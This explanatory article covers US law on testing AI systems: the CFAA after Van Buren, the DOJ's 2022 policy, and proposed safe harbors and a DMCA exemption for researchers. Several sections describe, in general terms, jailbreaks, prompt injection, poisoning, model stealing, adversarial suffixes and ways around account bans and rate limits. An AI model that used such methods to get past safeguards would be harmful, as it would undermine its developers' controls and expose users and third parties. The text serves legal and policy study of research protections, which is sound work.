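# Legal protections and safe harbors for good-faith AI security researchers

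## Anti-hacking law and AI testing, up to the 2023 CSET–Stanford report

Legal protections for good-faith AI security research are the laws, government policies and company promises that protect people who test AI systems they do not own. Good-faith research is testing done to find or fix flaws, designed to avoid harm, with results used mainly to improve safety or security. A safe harbor is a promise or legal rule that people who meet stated conditions will not be punished for conduct that might otherwise expose them to a claim. Without one, an outside tester in the United States can face legal action under anti-hacking law, under the copyright rule against bypassing technical locks (Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act), or for breach of contract, and can lose the account the testing depends on. Most of the debate has been about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA),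 the main federal anti-hacking law, which allows both prosecution and civil suits.

A researcher with an ordinary paid chatbot account might write prompts that get the chatbot to produce text its usage policy forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon, and then publish her method and a redacted version of the output. She would have used the same text box as every other customer, without guessing a password or opening anyone else's files, which raises the question of whether she hacked anything.

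### Access and damage

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) gives prosecutors two main ways to charge a researcher. One is section 1030(a)(2), which makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorization, or to exceed authorized access, and thereby obtain information. The statute defines exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person is not entitled to obtain or alter. The rule covers "protected" computers, a term that courts apply to practically anything connected to the internet, so an AI company's servers qualify.

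The other route to liability is causing damage, which does not require unauthorized access. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) makes it an offence to knowingly transmit a program, information, code or command and, by doing so, intentionally cause damage without authorization. The statute defines damage as harm to the "integrity or availability" of a system, a program or the information they hold. A familiar example is flooding a server until it stops responding.

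The penalties are heavy enough to affect whether someone runs a test. A first access offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the offender sought financial gain, acted to further another crime or tort, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. Intentional damage carries up to ten years if it causes one of several listed harms, such as $5,000 of losses within a year.

Companies can also sue over violations, usually by showing the same $5,000 of loss. The statute defines loss to include the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage, and a few engineers' work could reach $5,000 quickly. But those costs count only if there was a violation.

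### What *Van Buren* settled

Until 2021, the answer for the chatbot researcher depended partly on where they were. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) counted a four-to-three split among the federal appeals courts. In four circuits, covering states including Illinois, Massachusetts and Texas, a user could exceed authorized access by using a system for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaking an agreement or terms of service. In the other three, covering states including New York and California, a user exceeded authorized access only by getting around a technical barrier and reaching information that was off limits for any purpose.

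The Supreme Court took up the question in *Van Buren v. United States*. Van Buren, a police officer with valid access to a police database, looked up information in order to sell it. Prosecutors won a felony conviction by arguing that his corrupt purpose took him beyond his authorized access. The appeals court upheld the conviction, but the Supreme Court reversed. Under its "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, a person either may enter a given area of a computer, such as a file, folder or database, or may not. Someone who may enter does not exceed authorized access by entering for a bad reason.

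That helps the chatbot researcher, because her subscription gives her access to the system and the usage policy limits only what she may do with that access. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, explained that the rejected reading had let private companies turn their terms of use into criminal law.

In a footnote, however, the justices declined to decide whether only technical limits can make access unauthorized, or whether contracts and policies can too. Schneier on Security's *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA* (2021) welcomed the decision but called this footnote confusing, because the Court seemed to have just answered the question it set aside. The footnote and the ruling can be roughly reconciled. A rule about how a person uses information she is allowed to see does not make her access unauthorized, but a written rule barring her from an area entirely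 might.

### Attacks without a break-in

Many attacks on AI models involve only asking the model questions, whereas traditional hacking usually involves getting somewhere the owner meant to keep closed. Siva Kumar and colleagues, writing a year before *Van Buren*, were among the first to work through how the CFAA applies to each kind of attack. They imagined a paid image-recognition service, with terms borrowed from Google's, and a legitimate customer who cannot see the training data or the algorithm. They then asked which attacks would violate which CFAA provisions. The Supreme Court later chose the narrow reading of "exceeds authorized access", as they expected, so the middle column below is now the more useful guide to the access offence.

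| Attack | Access offence, narrow reading | Damage offence |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion: altering an input so the model misclassifies it | No | No |
| Model inversion or membership inference: deducing facts about the training data from answers | No | No |
| Model stealing: building a copy from many queries and answers | No | No |
| Reprogramming: making the model do a task its creator did not intend | No | Yes |
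| Poisoning: corrupting data on which the model trains | No | Yes |
| Tampering with a model in the supply chain | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting ordinary flaws in the underlying software | Yes | Yes |

The evasion row covers attacks like the one in which researchers got ransomware past the antivirus product Cylance by appending harmless code from a game. Cylance misclassified the ransomware, but nobody had bypassed a login or deleted a file. Model stealing has the same legal result, even though it may copy something valuable. In one experiment, the copies were more than 80 percent accurate and cost less than $3 each to make. Under the broader reading of the law that four circuits followed at the time, stealing a model might have been an offence, because typical terms forbid reverse engineering.

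Reprogramming also involves only sending queries, yet Siva Kumar and colleagues thought it impaired the system's integrity and so counted as damage. Their example was an image classifier that researchers had repurposed to count squares. A chatbot that someone has talked out of its safety rules could fit under either evasion or reprogramming, because it has been fooled and is also doing a job its maker tried to prevent. The case for "no damage" seems stronger, since the model answers the next customer as it did before, but the 2020 analysis does not guarantee that result.

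Three of its four authors, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, were less reassuring in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024). The paper examines prompt injection, in which a user writes inputs that make a language model ignore its instructions. It concludes that there is a reasonable case that this violates the CFAA even when the user is testing in good faith, though it leaves room for narrower readings. The Court's gate metaphor in *Van Buren* is hard to apply here. A prompt may pass through a safety filter, and the application then wraps it in hidden instructions before the model receives it. It is unclear whether any of this counts as a gate, or whether a language model has separate "areas" at all. Kilovaty's *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024) likewise argues that some forms of prompt injection may break federal law.

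Much of this argument relies on a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. The form is open to everyone, but the legal scholar Orin Kerr, whom Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* cites, regards the attack as plainly unauthorized. A prompt that extracts another customer's data resembles SQL injection, but one that makes the model write a forbidden paragraph resembles it less, because the model composes the paragraph instead of retrieving it from a restricted area.

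So the chatbot researcher probably has not violated the CFAA, though the law is unsettled. Companies have reason to call such conduct hacking. In 2024, when OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, it wrote that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use.

### A new account after a ban

Now suppose the company notices the prompts and suspends the account, and the researcher signs up again with a different email address. This changes the answer, but how much depends on what the company told her.

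The best guide is *9-48.000*, the Department of Justice's charging policy for federal prosecutors, named for its section number in the department's manual. Under this policy, prosecutors will not argue that breaking the terms of service automatically ended a user's authorization, so tests a researcher ran before being suspended remain authorized. They also treat using a pseudonym or fictional account, by itself, as a contract matter. But once the system's owner expressly revokes authorization, for example through an unambiguous written demand to stop that the person receives and understands, the department considers any later access unauthorized.

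A letter telling the researcher by name to stay off the service would meet that description. It is less clear whether an automated notice closing one account for a policy breach would, since it may not tell her that she personally can never return. The law is even less clear in civil suits. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* lists cease-and-desist letters among the methods that may or may not close a CFAA gate, and predicts that courts will read the gate metaphor narrowly. A cautious researcher would assume that an explicit ban turns a weak hacking claim into a serious one.

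### The 2022 charging policy

The same policy contains the closest equivalent to a safe harbor in federal anti-hacking enforcement. The Department of Justice announced it on May 19, 2022, directing prosecutors for the first time not to charge people for good-faith security research. Prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant's conduct was, and was intended to be, such research.

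The department took its definition from the Register of Copyrights, who had recommended it in October 2021 for exemptions to Section 1201. The researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability in good faith, and must do so in a way designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public. The researcher must also use the findings primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of devices, machines or online services, or of their users. Looking for vulnerabilities in order to extort the owner does not qualify, even if the person calls it research.

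Each condition gives a prosecutor something to dispute. "Solely" is a strict requirement for researchers who also want a publication, a bounty or a reputation. It is unclear whether a chatbot that writes something it should not has a "security flaw or vulnerability". The term fits trustworthiness research even less well, because that research tests for bias, harmful output and other faults that are not security flaws in the usual sense. But the instruction to decline applies to CFAA prosecutions generally, so it can help AI testers against a damage charge as well as an access charge.

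Only federal prosecutors must follow the policy, and they must consult the department's computer-crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA. By its own terms, the policy creates no right that a defendant can enforce in court. Albert and colleagues observed that it could change at any time. They also noted that California's anti-hacking statute closely resembles the CFAA, and state prosecutors apply such laws without reference to the federal manual. The policy also does not stop an AI company from suing, which is why a commentary on JD Supra, a legal analysis site, warned researchers not to take it as a concrete assurance against liability. In *DOJ’s New CFAA Policy is a Good Start*, reposted by Dissent (2022), Andrew Crocker of EFF called the policy an important step that did not go far enough.

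### Permission, contracts and accounts

A company can remove much of the uncertainty by giving permission for testing, because both CFAA routes to liability depend on a lack of authorization. It can do this through a vulnerability disclosure policy, in which it publishes rules on what outsiders may test and how they must report what they find. Anyone who follows those rules has permission, so no court needs to decide which parts of the system were off limits.

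The permission covers only what the policy describes. A policy written for stolen passwords and leaking databases may not mention model behaviour, which would leave a chatbot researcher without permission. A policy also cannot waive the rights of other people whose data or systems a test touches.

The company can still sue the researcher for breach of contract under state law, because she accepted the terms of service and the usage policy when she opened her account, and *Van Buren* did not cancel that agreement. Such a claim carries no prison term or criminal record, and the company would have to show what the breach cost it, which may be hard when the only result is an embarrassing blog post. Siva Kumar and colleagues cited these remedies as a reason to keep the CFAA narrow, since companies with a real loss could already sue. They added that criminals ignore long lists of forbidden uses,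 but the lists have what lawyers call a chilling effect on researchers, who read them and hold back.

A company can suspend an account without making a legal claim. If it decides that a researcher has broken its policy, it can cut off access, often to the only version of the system that outsiders can test. Winning every argument about the CFAA would not get the account back, so the safe-harbor proposals of 2024 dealt with lawsuits and suspensions separately.

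### The workshop and its report

In July 2022, a year after *Van Buren* and two months after the charging policy, a group of specialists met to discuss attacks on AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a programme on technology and geopolitics within Stanford's Cyber Policy Center convened the workshop. The resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), came out in April 2023. Its seventeen authors included people from Microsoft, NVIDIA, DeepMind and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, along with academics and lawyers. Staff of OpenAI and Meta also took part in the workshop but did not help write the report.

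ChatGPT did not yet exist when they met, and there was little evidence of real attacks. As of September 2022, the authors knew of only one entry for a machine learning model in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of software flaws. They attributed this partly to the fact that companies rarely disclose attacks against them.

They mainly discussed whether ordinary cybersecurity practice can handle flaws in AI, and the difficulties they described directly affect what a researcher can report and when. With conventional software, someone finds a mistake in the code and the vendor corrects it. A flaw in an AI model tends to arise from the interaction between training data and training algorithm, so there may be no faulty line of code to identify. Fixing the flaw may require retraining the model, which is expensive, can make the model worse at its normal work, and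 may introduce new flaws. Some weaknesses also disappear or change as a company updates the model.

It is often unclear what counts as a flaw in an AI system. Musser and colleagues gave the example of a person who wears sunglasses to make facial recognition harder, which may or may not count as an attack. It is also unclear whether a chatbot's bad answer to a strange question reveals a flaw. This matters legally because both the 2022 charging policy and most disclosure policies protect the search for "vulnerabilities".

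The report records in an endnote that workshop participants disagreed about how the difficulty of patching should affect disclosure. Under coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in software security, a researcher tells the vendor privately and keeps quiet until a patch is ready. One participant thought that flaws without patches called for more secrecy, since publishing them gives attackers something that still works. Another argued that the quiet period benefits society mainly by encouraging vendors to produce a patch, and that if no patch is coming, users should hear about the weakness so they can protect themselves. Participants reached no consensus on whether or how to change the practice.

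If a company's policy protects only those outside testers who stay silent until a flaw is fixed, and the flaw cannot be fixed, a tester may have to choose between publishing and keeping her protection. A fixed deadline would avoid that but would sometimes mean publishing an attack that still works, and the endnote does not recommend either approach.

The first of the report's two legal recommendations, 3.1, is that US agencies with authority over cybersecurity should clarify how AI security fits within their powers and set minimum security standards. Musser and colleagues found existing guidance vague, and complained that many agencies had ignored or barely answered a 2019 executive order requiring them to document their possible authority over AI. The recommendation concerns the duties of companies that build and deploy AI, and has little to do with the people who test it.

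Recommendation 3.2 advises against amending anti-hacking law to specifically cover attacks on AI. The authors accepted that the CFAA might miss some of these attacks because they require no unauthorized access. But they thought a new crime of "AI hacking" would probably be too broad, as critics had long said of the CFAA itself, and that malicious attacks were likely to be illegal already. Someone who injures a bystander by putting tape on a stop sign so that a self-driving car reads it as a speed limit may escape the CFAA but could face a charge such as endangerment. Wire fraud could cover many attacks that cause financial loss. For the rest, the authors preferred to wait and see how the courts handled the issues.

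That restraint helped researchers, because a badly drafted offence would have covered their work too. Waiting for the courts to clarify the law is harder on them, because a court can do so only after somebody has been sued or charged, and few academics will volunteer to be the defendant.

Most of the report's legal reasoning was not new. It cites a 2021 talk at the Black Hat security conference, "Smashing the ML Stack for Fun and Lawsuits" by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and Kendra Albert, on how the CFAA applies to machine learning and for the point that many attacks involve no unauthorized access. The two had already set out the analysis with Penney and Schneier in 2020. Siva Kumar helped organise the workshop and co-wrote the report, and Albert, then at Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, attended the workshop.

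Protection for researchers was a small part of the 2023 CSET–Stanford report. In the main text, Musser and colleagues noted that it is disputed whether the CFAA covers good-faith researchers, and that disclosure programmes can reduce their risk. They mentioned the 2022 charging policy only in an endnote. They advised against new laws to punish attacks on AI, but did not propose a safe harbor. In their eleven recommendations, they did not ask companies to promise not to sue or suspend testers, or ask Congress to exempt them.

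## The 2024 call for legal and technical safe harbors

On March 5, 2024, eleven months after the CSET–Stanford report, a group of AI researchers published an open letter asking companies including OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and Midjourney for protection that the report had not proposed. They wanted a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue or threaten researchers who follow a company's disclosure rules. They also wanted "more equitable access", as quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), with independent reviewers handling researchers' applications so that those who followed the rules would not lose their accounts. This second request became the technical safe harbor, a promise not to suspend accounts for good-faith testing and to restore those wrongly suspended.

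The launch-day news story *Top AI researchers ask OpenAI, Meta and more to allow independent research* (2024) reported more than 100 signatories, including the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang, the journalist Julia Angwin, and the former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, reported over 350 by June 28.

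*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 23 authors led from MIT, Princeton and Stanford, contains the evidence and the detailed terms. The idea came from research on social media. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University asked Facebook to let public-interest researchers collect data automatically and create research accounts, both of which Facebook's terms forbade. Facebook considered this for months and refused, saying it could not tell good-faith from bad-faith use. It later suspended the accounts of two New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data donated by volunteers. The institute's *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research* (2022) proposed an exemption in law instead.

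AI companies have even more control than social media platforms over who studies their systems. People can read many social media posts without the platform's help, but they need an account to use most leading chatbots and cannot see what the chatbots tell anyone else.

### Seven companies' policies in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the published policies of seven developers. All except Cohere had terms of service that prohibited much of this research, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety rules. The table gives each company's grades for legal protection and for how openly it enforced its rules.

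| Company and system | Legal safe harbor | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives users reasons | Offers appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Partial | Yes | No | Partial |
| Google, Gemini | No | No | Partial | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Partial | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | No | No | Partial | Partial |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Partial | No | No | No |
| Midjourney, version 6 | No | No | No | Partial |
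| Cohere, Command | Partial | No | No | No |

No company received the top rating for its safe harbor, and the "partial" ratings cover quite different policies. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research. Cohere allowed adversarial testing but made no explicit promise about lawsuits. OpenAI had recently extended its protection to some safety research after reading a draft of the paper. Google's "no" is debatable, since the paper's own announcement, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, credited Google with legal protections for security research.

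### The Midjourney bans

Written policies do not show how often companies punish anyone. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders cannot check whether the suspensions were unfair.

They could describe one case because the researcher, Reid Southen, was a co-author and had already gone public. In December 2023 Southen, a concept artist who has worked on films including *The Hunger Games*, noticed that Midjourney's new version produced near-copies of film stills from short prompts. He and the scholar Gary Marcus tested it further and reported the results in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*. Prompts that named no film or character still produced a recognisable Darth Vader,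 and the single word "screencap" produced images that looked like frames from films. The pair found hundreds of recognisable characters in two weeks.

Marcus reports in *An artist fights back* that Midjourney revoked Southen's access and wiped his history within a day of his first posts. Southen opened new accounts to finish the work, and the company banned those too. He told VentureBeat, in *Experts call for legal safe harbor*, that three bans had cost him nearly $300. Just before Christmas, Midjourney added to its terms a warning that trying to violate intellectual property rights could lead to legal action or a permanent ban.

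Marcus and Southen concluded that the company was apparently trying to suppress their findings. The timing is consistent with that, but a company looking only at the prompts might also have thought Southen was mass-producing copies of film stills. Whatever the company's motive, he had no guaranteed way to regain access. Each new account he opened after a ban also strengthened a possible CFAA claim against him, even though he was only continuing the same tests.

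### How much research was lost

The evidence for a wider chilling effect is thinner and comes from informal discussions among the authors and colleagues who test AI systems. Participants described researchers who waited to see what happened to whoever went first, chose milder tests (text instead of images, for example), or shared sensitive findings only with close contacts.

Longpre and colleagues admit that this sample is skewed. It leaves out people who chose not to do safety research, had no access or were put off by the legal risk. The discussions could understate the problem because the people most affected are missing. But nobody can use them to estimate how much research the companies' rules prevented.

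Plenty of research was happening anyway. The paper cites about twenty outside studies of weaknesses in released models and describes enforcement at OpenAI as often lax. Klyman and colleagues reply in their memo that much of this work comes from labs with direct connections to the companies they assess, and that less well-connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. In an October talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) added that some feared hurting their chances of a job at those companies, which is plausible but also rests on conversations.

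### The legal commitment

The paper provides model wording for companies to adopt for both promises. In the legal one, the company promises not to threaten or bring legal action against good-faith researchers who comply with its vulnerability disclosure policy. It waives any claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) for bypassing technical measures that protect the services the policy covers. It also declares the research "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws. This declaration is more useful than a promise not to sue because it could also help a researcher facing prosecution.

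The company then waives any part of its terms of service or usage policy that would prohibit the research, but only for work done under the disclosure policy. Without the waiver, researchers could face contract claims, since jailbreaking a model usually means asking for something the usage policy forbids.

The last clause deals with lawsuits by third parties, such as a film studio whose characters appear in the test images. The company promises only to take steps to make known that the researcher acted in good faith, and does not offer to pay for her lawyer or any damages. The letter and the first version of the paper used the word "indemnifying", which normally means covering someone's losses, but the draft clauses never went that far. *Position* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July, replaced the word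 with "protecting".

### The technical commitment and the researcher's duties

The promise about accounts is weaker because it commits the company only to "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise them for good-faith research. The company must not limit research on the grounds that the results could hurt its interests. It must run an access programme with independent, transparent and timely review of proposals, and offer a transparent appeal when it restricts an account for alleged misuse. If it has penalised good-faith research, it must reinstate the account.

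The proposed legal and technical safe harbors would both cover research on any behaviour of the AI system, including output that the usage policy forbids. To allow this, Longpre and colleagues widened the Justice Department's 2022 definition of good-faith research, which is limited to security flaws. The wider definition would include trustworthiness research, which most existing safe harbors left out.

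In return, the researcher tests only the systems the policy covers and reports flaws promptly. She keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and for longer if releasing them would break the law. She must not disrupt the service, destroy data, violate anyone's privacy or make the product worse for other users. If a flaw exposes other people's data, she has to stop, report it immediately and delete her copies.

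The 90-day limit prevents a company from keeping a researcher quiet indefinitely by failing to fix a flaw, a problem the CSET–Stanford workshop had left unresolved. Prompt reporting also requires a reporting channel, which many AI researchers lacked. Longpre described them searching for the email addresses of individual employees, sometimes at several companies, because one attack can work on many models.

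### Who judges good faith

Anthropic and Meta already had safe harbors for security research, but each company reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered removing that discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. A company with that discretion can judge a researcher's good faith after seeing the results, when it has a reason to find fault with anyone whose findings embarrassed it. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to run a test without knowing whether the safe harbor will protect them.

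If the company sued a researcher, a court could decide whether she had followed the rules. Few people will go to court over a suspended account, so the authors looked for other outsiders to judge those cases.

One option is to vet researchers in advance. Universities, nonprofits or the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing resources with researchers, would decide who gets access. Each institution would have its own access keys, which identify whose software is using the model, and would answer for any misuse traced to those keys. Meta had already given researchers access to social media data through a similar arrangement with the University of Michigan. The authors acknowledge that this could fail if companies picked only a few partners or shut out their critics.

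The alternative is to review suspensions afterwards, although the version sketched in the paper still requires researchers to register their affiliation, topics and timetable first. The company could suspend any unregistered account that its systems flagged. For registered accounts, staff would check that the researcher belonged to a recognised institution, that the violations matched her plan and that she had not broken the disclosure policy. Anyone still suspended could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a time limit of perhaps 30 days.

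Southen, whom the paper lists without an institution, might well have failed that check. The Knight First Amendment Institute had avoided this problem by protecting projects instead of people, partly because much useful research comes from people without formal credentials. Longpre and colleagues follow the same principle for lawsuits, but their plan for accounts relies on credentials. A company reviewing thousands of flagged accounts needs something it can check quickly, but checking credentials puts the independent testers whom the letter was meant to help at a disadvantage.

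### The risk of misuse

The main objection, which Facebook raised in 2018, is that people with bad intentions will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues take their reply from the Knight proposal: protection depends on what the person did, judged afterwards, and not on the claim alone. If a company sued, the person would have to show that they had stayed within the rules. Someone who had used a model to run a scam could not show that, so the company could still sue them as before.

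This works well for lawsuits, because a court can wait for the facts. Account suspensions are harder, because a company has to decide quickly whether to cut off a user who seems to be extracting instructions for a weapon, and a later finding of bad faith will not take the instructions back. The user could even report the flaw on time and keep what he learned. Registration and vetting reduce this risk, which is probably why the proposal includes them even though they exclude some people.

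In an appendix, Longpre and colleagues wrote that their proposal needed "more robust engagement with counterarguments" and that the trade-offs deserved more empirical analysis. Klyman and colleagues were much more confident in the June memo, writing that safety testing brings no additional safety risks because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. That claim seems too strong for flaws that a company cannot fix, because publishing them after 90 days may give a working attack to people who would never have found it themselves.

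Most of what is known about the companies' views comes from the researchers who proposed the safe harbors. Kapoor told VentureBeat in March that most of the companies they had contacted were still looking at the proposal, and that he knew of no firm commitments. He accepted that companies may have good reasons to ban some uses, but objected to applying the same terms to malicious users and safety researchers. According to a memo by Klyman and colleagues, by June some companies supported the idea, but many legal teams were averse to risk. Several companies, which the memo does not name, had indicated that they would not change their policies until the government compelled them.

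### From voluntary promises to Congress

In the memo, Klyman and colleagues therefore asked Congress for two changes. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2024 had already directed the Pentagon to set up a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, for the AI models it was adopting. The bounty covered only security vulnerabilities, and they wanted it to cover unsafe model behaviour too. They also wanted the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act to include a safe harbor for research on generative AI. The bill already had one for social media research, taken almost word for word from the Knight First Amendment Institute's draft. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) argued again the following February that policymakers should require safe harbors if companies would not adopt them voluntarily.

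A statute modeled on the Knight draft would bind even companies that refuse to promise anything, and would block criminal liability as well as civil claims. But the draft let platforms keep their technical barriers and add new ones, so such a law would not have restored Southen's account.

### Criminal law

A company can give up only its own claims. Prosecutors can still charge researchers under the CFAA, or under Section 1201 of the DMCA if they violate it wilfully and for financial gain. A company's permission may weaken a hacking charge, but it does not help when the content itself is illegal. Longpre and colleagues warn that in some jurisdictions it can be a crime to knowingly prompt a model for certain material, even for red teaming, and that this is a particular problem with image and video generators. A researcher who tests whether an image generator will make sexual images of children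 may commit an offence if it does, even with the company's written consent. Longpre and colleagues asked governments for clear guidelines and, where appropriate, safe harbors for such tests, and noted that guaranteed protection might require legislation.

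## The refused copyright exemption and later attempts to change the law

While Longpre and colleagues were asking companies for promises, some of the group were also asking the federal government to remove one of the legal risks. Section 1201 of the DMCA forbids bypassing a technological protection measure, a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Copyright covers computer programs, so bypassing the lock on one can be illegal even if no copyright infringement follows.

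Because that rule can block lawful uses, the statute allows temporary exemptions. Every three years the Copyright Office invites petitions for them. Its head, the Register of Copyrights, recommends exemptions to the Librarian of Congress, who adopts them as regulations. Petitioners must prove that Section 1201 itself is harming a non-infringing use, or probably will within three years.

Security researchers already had an exemption. It covers good-faith work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", on a device the researcher lawfully acquired or on a system whose owner or operator has authorized the testing. Like the 2022 charging policy, which borrowed the exemption's definition of good faith, it may not cover tests for bias. A model that treats housing applicants differently by race, for example, may be running exactly as its developer built it, so its bias may not count as a security flaw.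 Supporters of a new exemption wanted to close that gap.

### The petition and its opponents

Jonathan Weiss made the first request, which was narrow. He asked for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases", according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). He proposed no regulatory wording and did not take part in the hearings.

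Others soon asked for a broader exemption. The Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, and HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, wanted it to include other harmful output, such as sexual imagery and copies of copyrighted work. OpenPolicy, a technology-policy firm, argued that it should cover more kinds of AI than generative models. A group of academics including Klyman and Longpre supported the council's draft but preferred "trustworthiness" to its original term, "alignment", because they considered it broader and more familiar. By the time the council and the academics met the Office in August 2024, they were asking for an exemption "not limited to security or safety", as Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records.

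Three sets of opponents filed comments: ACT, a trade association for app makers; the two bodies that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and Joint Creators II, a coalition of copyright owners. The disc licensors pointed out that manufacturers were putting AI into televisions and Blu-ray players, so an exemption for any device that runs AI might let people strip the protection from films. ACT and Joint Creators II thought it was too early to make rules for such a new technology, and Joint Creators II called the petition a back door to new law.

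The opponents' most damaging objection was that nobody had identified a digital lock. They said that terms of service, not locks, held researchers back, and the Copyright Office cannot release anyone from a contract. Supporters replied by naming three supposed locks: account requirements, rate limits (caps on how many queries a user may send in a given time) and the safeguards that stop a model from producing unwanted output.

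The supporters also had allies in government. According to the Register, the Justice Department's computer-crime section wrote in April 2024 to stress the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI, and Senator Mark Warner wrote in May to do the same.

### Why the Register said no

In October 2024 the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the petition. She first narrowed the proposed class to generative AI systems offered as online services, because the evidence concerned services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. Researchers who download an open model such as Llama 2 can test it on their own machines, without an account that a company could suspend, and the petition's supporters had not identified any such project that ran into trouble.

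She also dropped the condition, which the supporters had carried over from the security exemption, that the system's owner or operator must have authorized the work. A researcher with the company's permission would not need an exemption, and the supporters' complaint was about companies that refused it.

Perlmutter doubted that a company could establish even a basic claim of copyright infringement against the researchers. If it could, she thought all four factors that courts weigh in deciding fair use would favour the researchers, because they study how code behaves, copy little of it and do not compete with the product. She did not decide whether copyright protects AI models, or whether someone who types prompts into a website gains access to the model itself or only to the programs between the user and the model.

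The petition failed on causation. Its supporters had to show that they could lawfully do the research if Section 1201 did not prohibit it. But even with an exemption, a company that runs a closed service could ban accounts, change the model during a study or withhold technical details of its output. Perlmutter quoted a warning by Longpre and colleagues that a legal safe harbor does not prevent suspensions, and used it as evidence that a copyright exemption would not help them. They had written the warning to explain why they also wanted a technical safe harbor.

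Perlmutter also found the evidence of harm weak. The jailbreaking study MasterKey left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main tests, partly because repeated failed attempts led to account suspension. That showed that account rules can limit research, but the researchers had not said that fear of Section 1201 stopped them from getting around the rules. After Midjourney banned the artist Southen, he opened more accounts and finished his project, and Perlmutter saw no sign that Midjourney had threatened him under Section 1201. She accepted that a chilling effect can exist without lawsuits or threatening letters, but she wanted at least one concrete example of research abandoned because of Section 1201. The exemption's supporters were responsible for providing that example, though such examples are hard to find because people who abandon a project rarely publish the fact.

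### Accounts, rate limits and safeguards

Perlmutter then tested each supposed lock against two definitions in the statute. A measure "effectively controls access" to a work if, in ordinary operation, it requires a user to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. A person circumvents the measure if, without that authority, they decrypt or descramble the work or otherwise bypass or disable the measure.

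A login system easily meets the first definition, because a password is information the user must supply. Breaking through the login system could therefore violate Section 1201. But the supporters described researchers who used valid credentials, either a colleague's or those for a new account opened with a different phone number and credit card. Most federal district courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials, even without permission, is not circumvention. Perlmutter agreed, and added in a footnote that she was not endorsing the conduct.

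Rate limits did not meet the first definition, because a user complies by sending fewer queries and does not have to supply anything to get in. The supporters had mentioned two ways around the limits. One is to wait longer after each error message before trying again. Perlmutter considered this closer to obeying the limit than to breaking it, and OpenAI's documentation shows users how to do it. The other is to send queries from changing IP addresses. On that method, she relied on a single court decision about a website that blocked traffic from certain providers, and she called the record thin.

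The safeguards were harder to analyze because there are several kinds. Some services use separate filters to check prompts and answers, some add hidden instructions to what the user types, and developers also train models to refuse. Perlmutter concluded that none of these controls access in the statute's sense, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts will get through. In one study, OpenAI's filters missed 60 percent of phishing-related content even when no one was trying to bypass them.

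She also doubted that a jailbreak circumvents anything. The system handles a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt, so the researcher may defeat the safeguard's purpose without switching it off. Perlmutter thought the same was probably true of adversarial suffixes, strings of apparent gibberish that make a model comply, although she considered these the closest in the record to ordinary circumvention. Fine-tuning, a customer's further training of a model on new data, can weaken the model's safeguards by accident, so it is hard to call those safeguards a lock.

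This part of her analysis seems the most open to challenge. A filter applies a process to every prompt, and a company could argue that users gain access by passing it. The company would still have to identify the copyrighted work that the filter controls access to, and a refused answer to a question about explosives doesn't obviously qualify.

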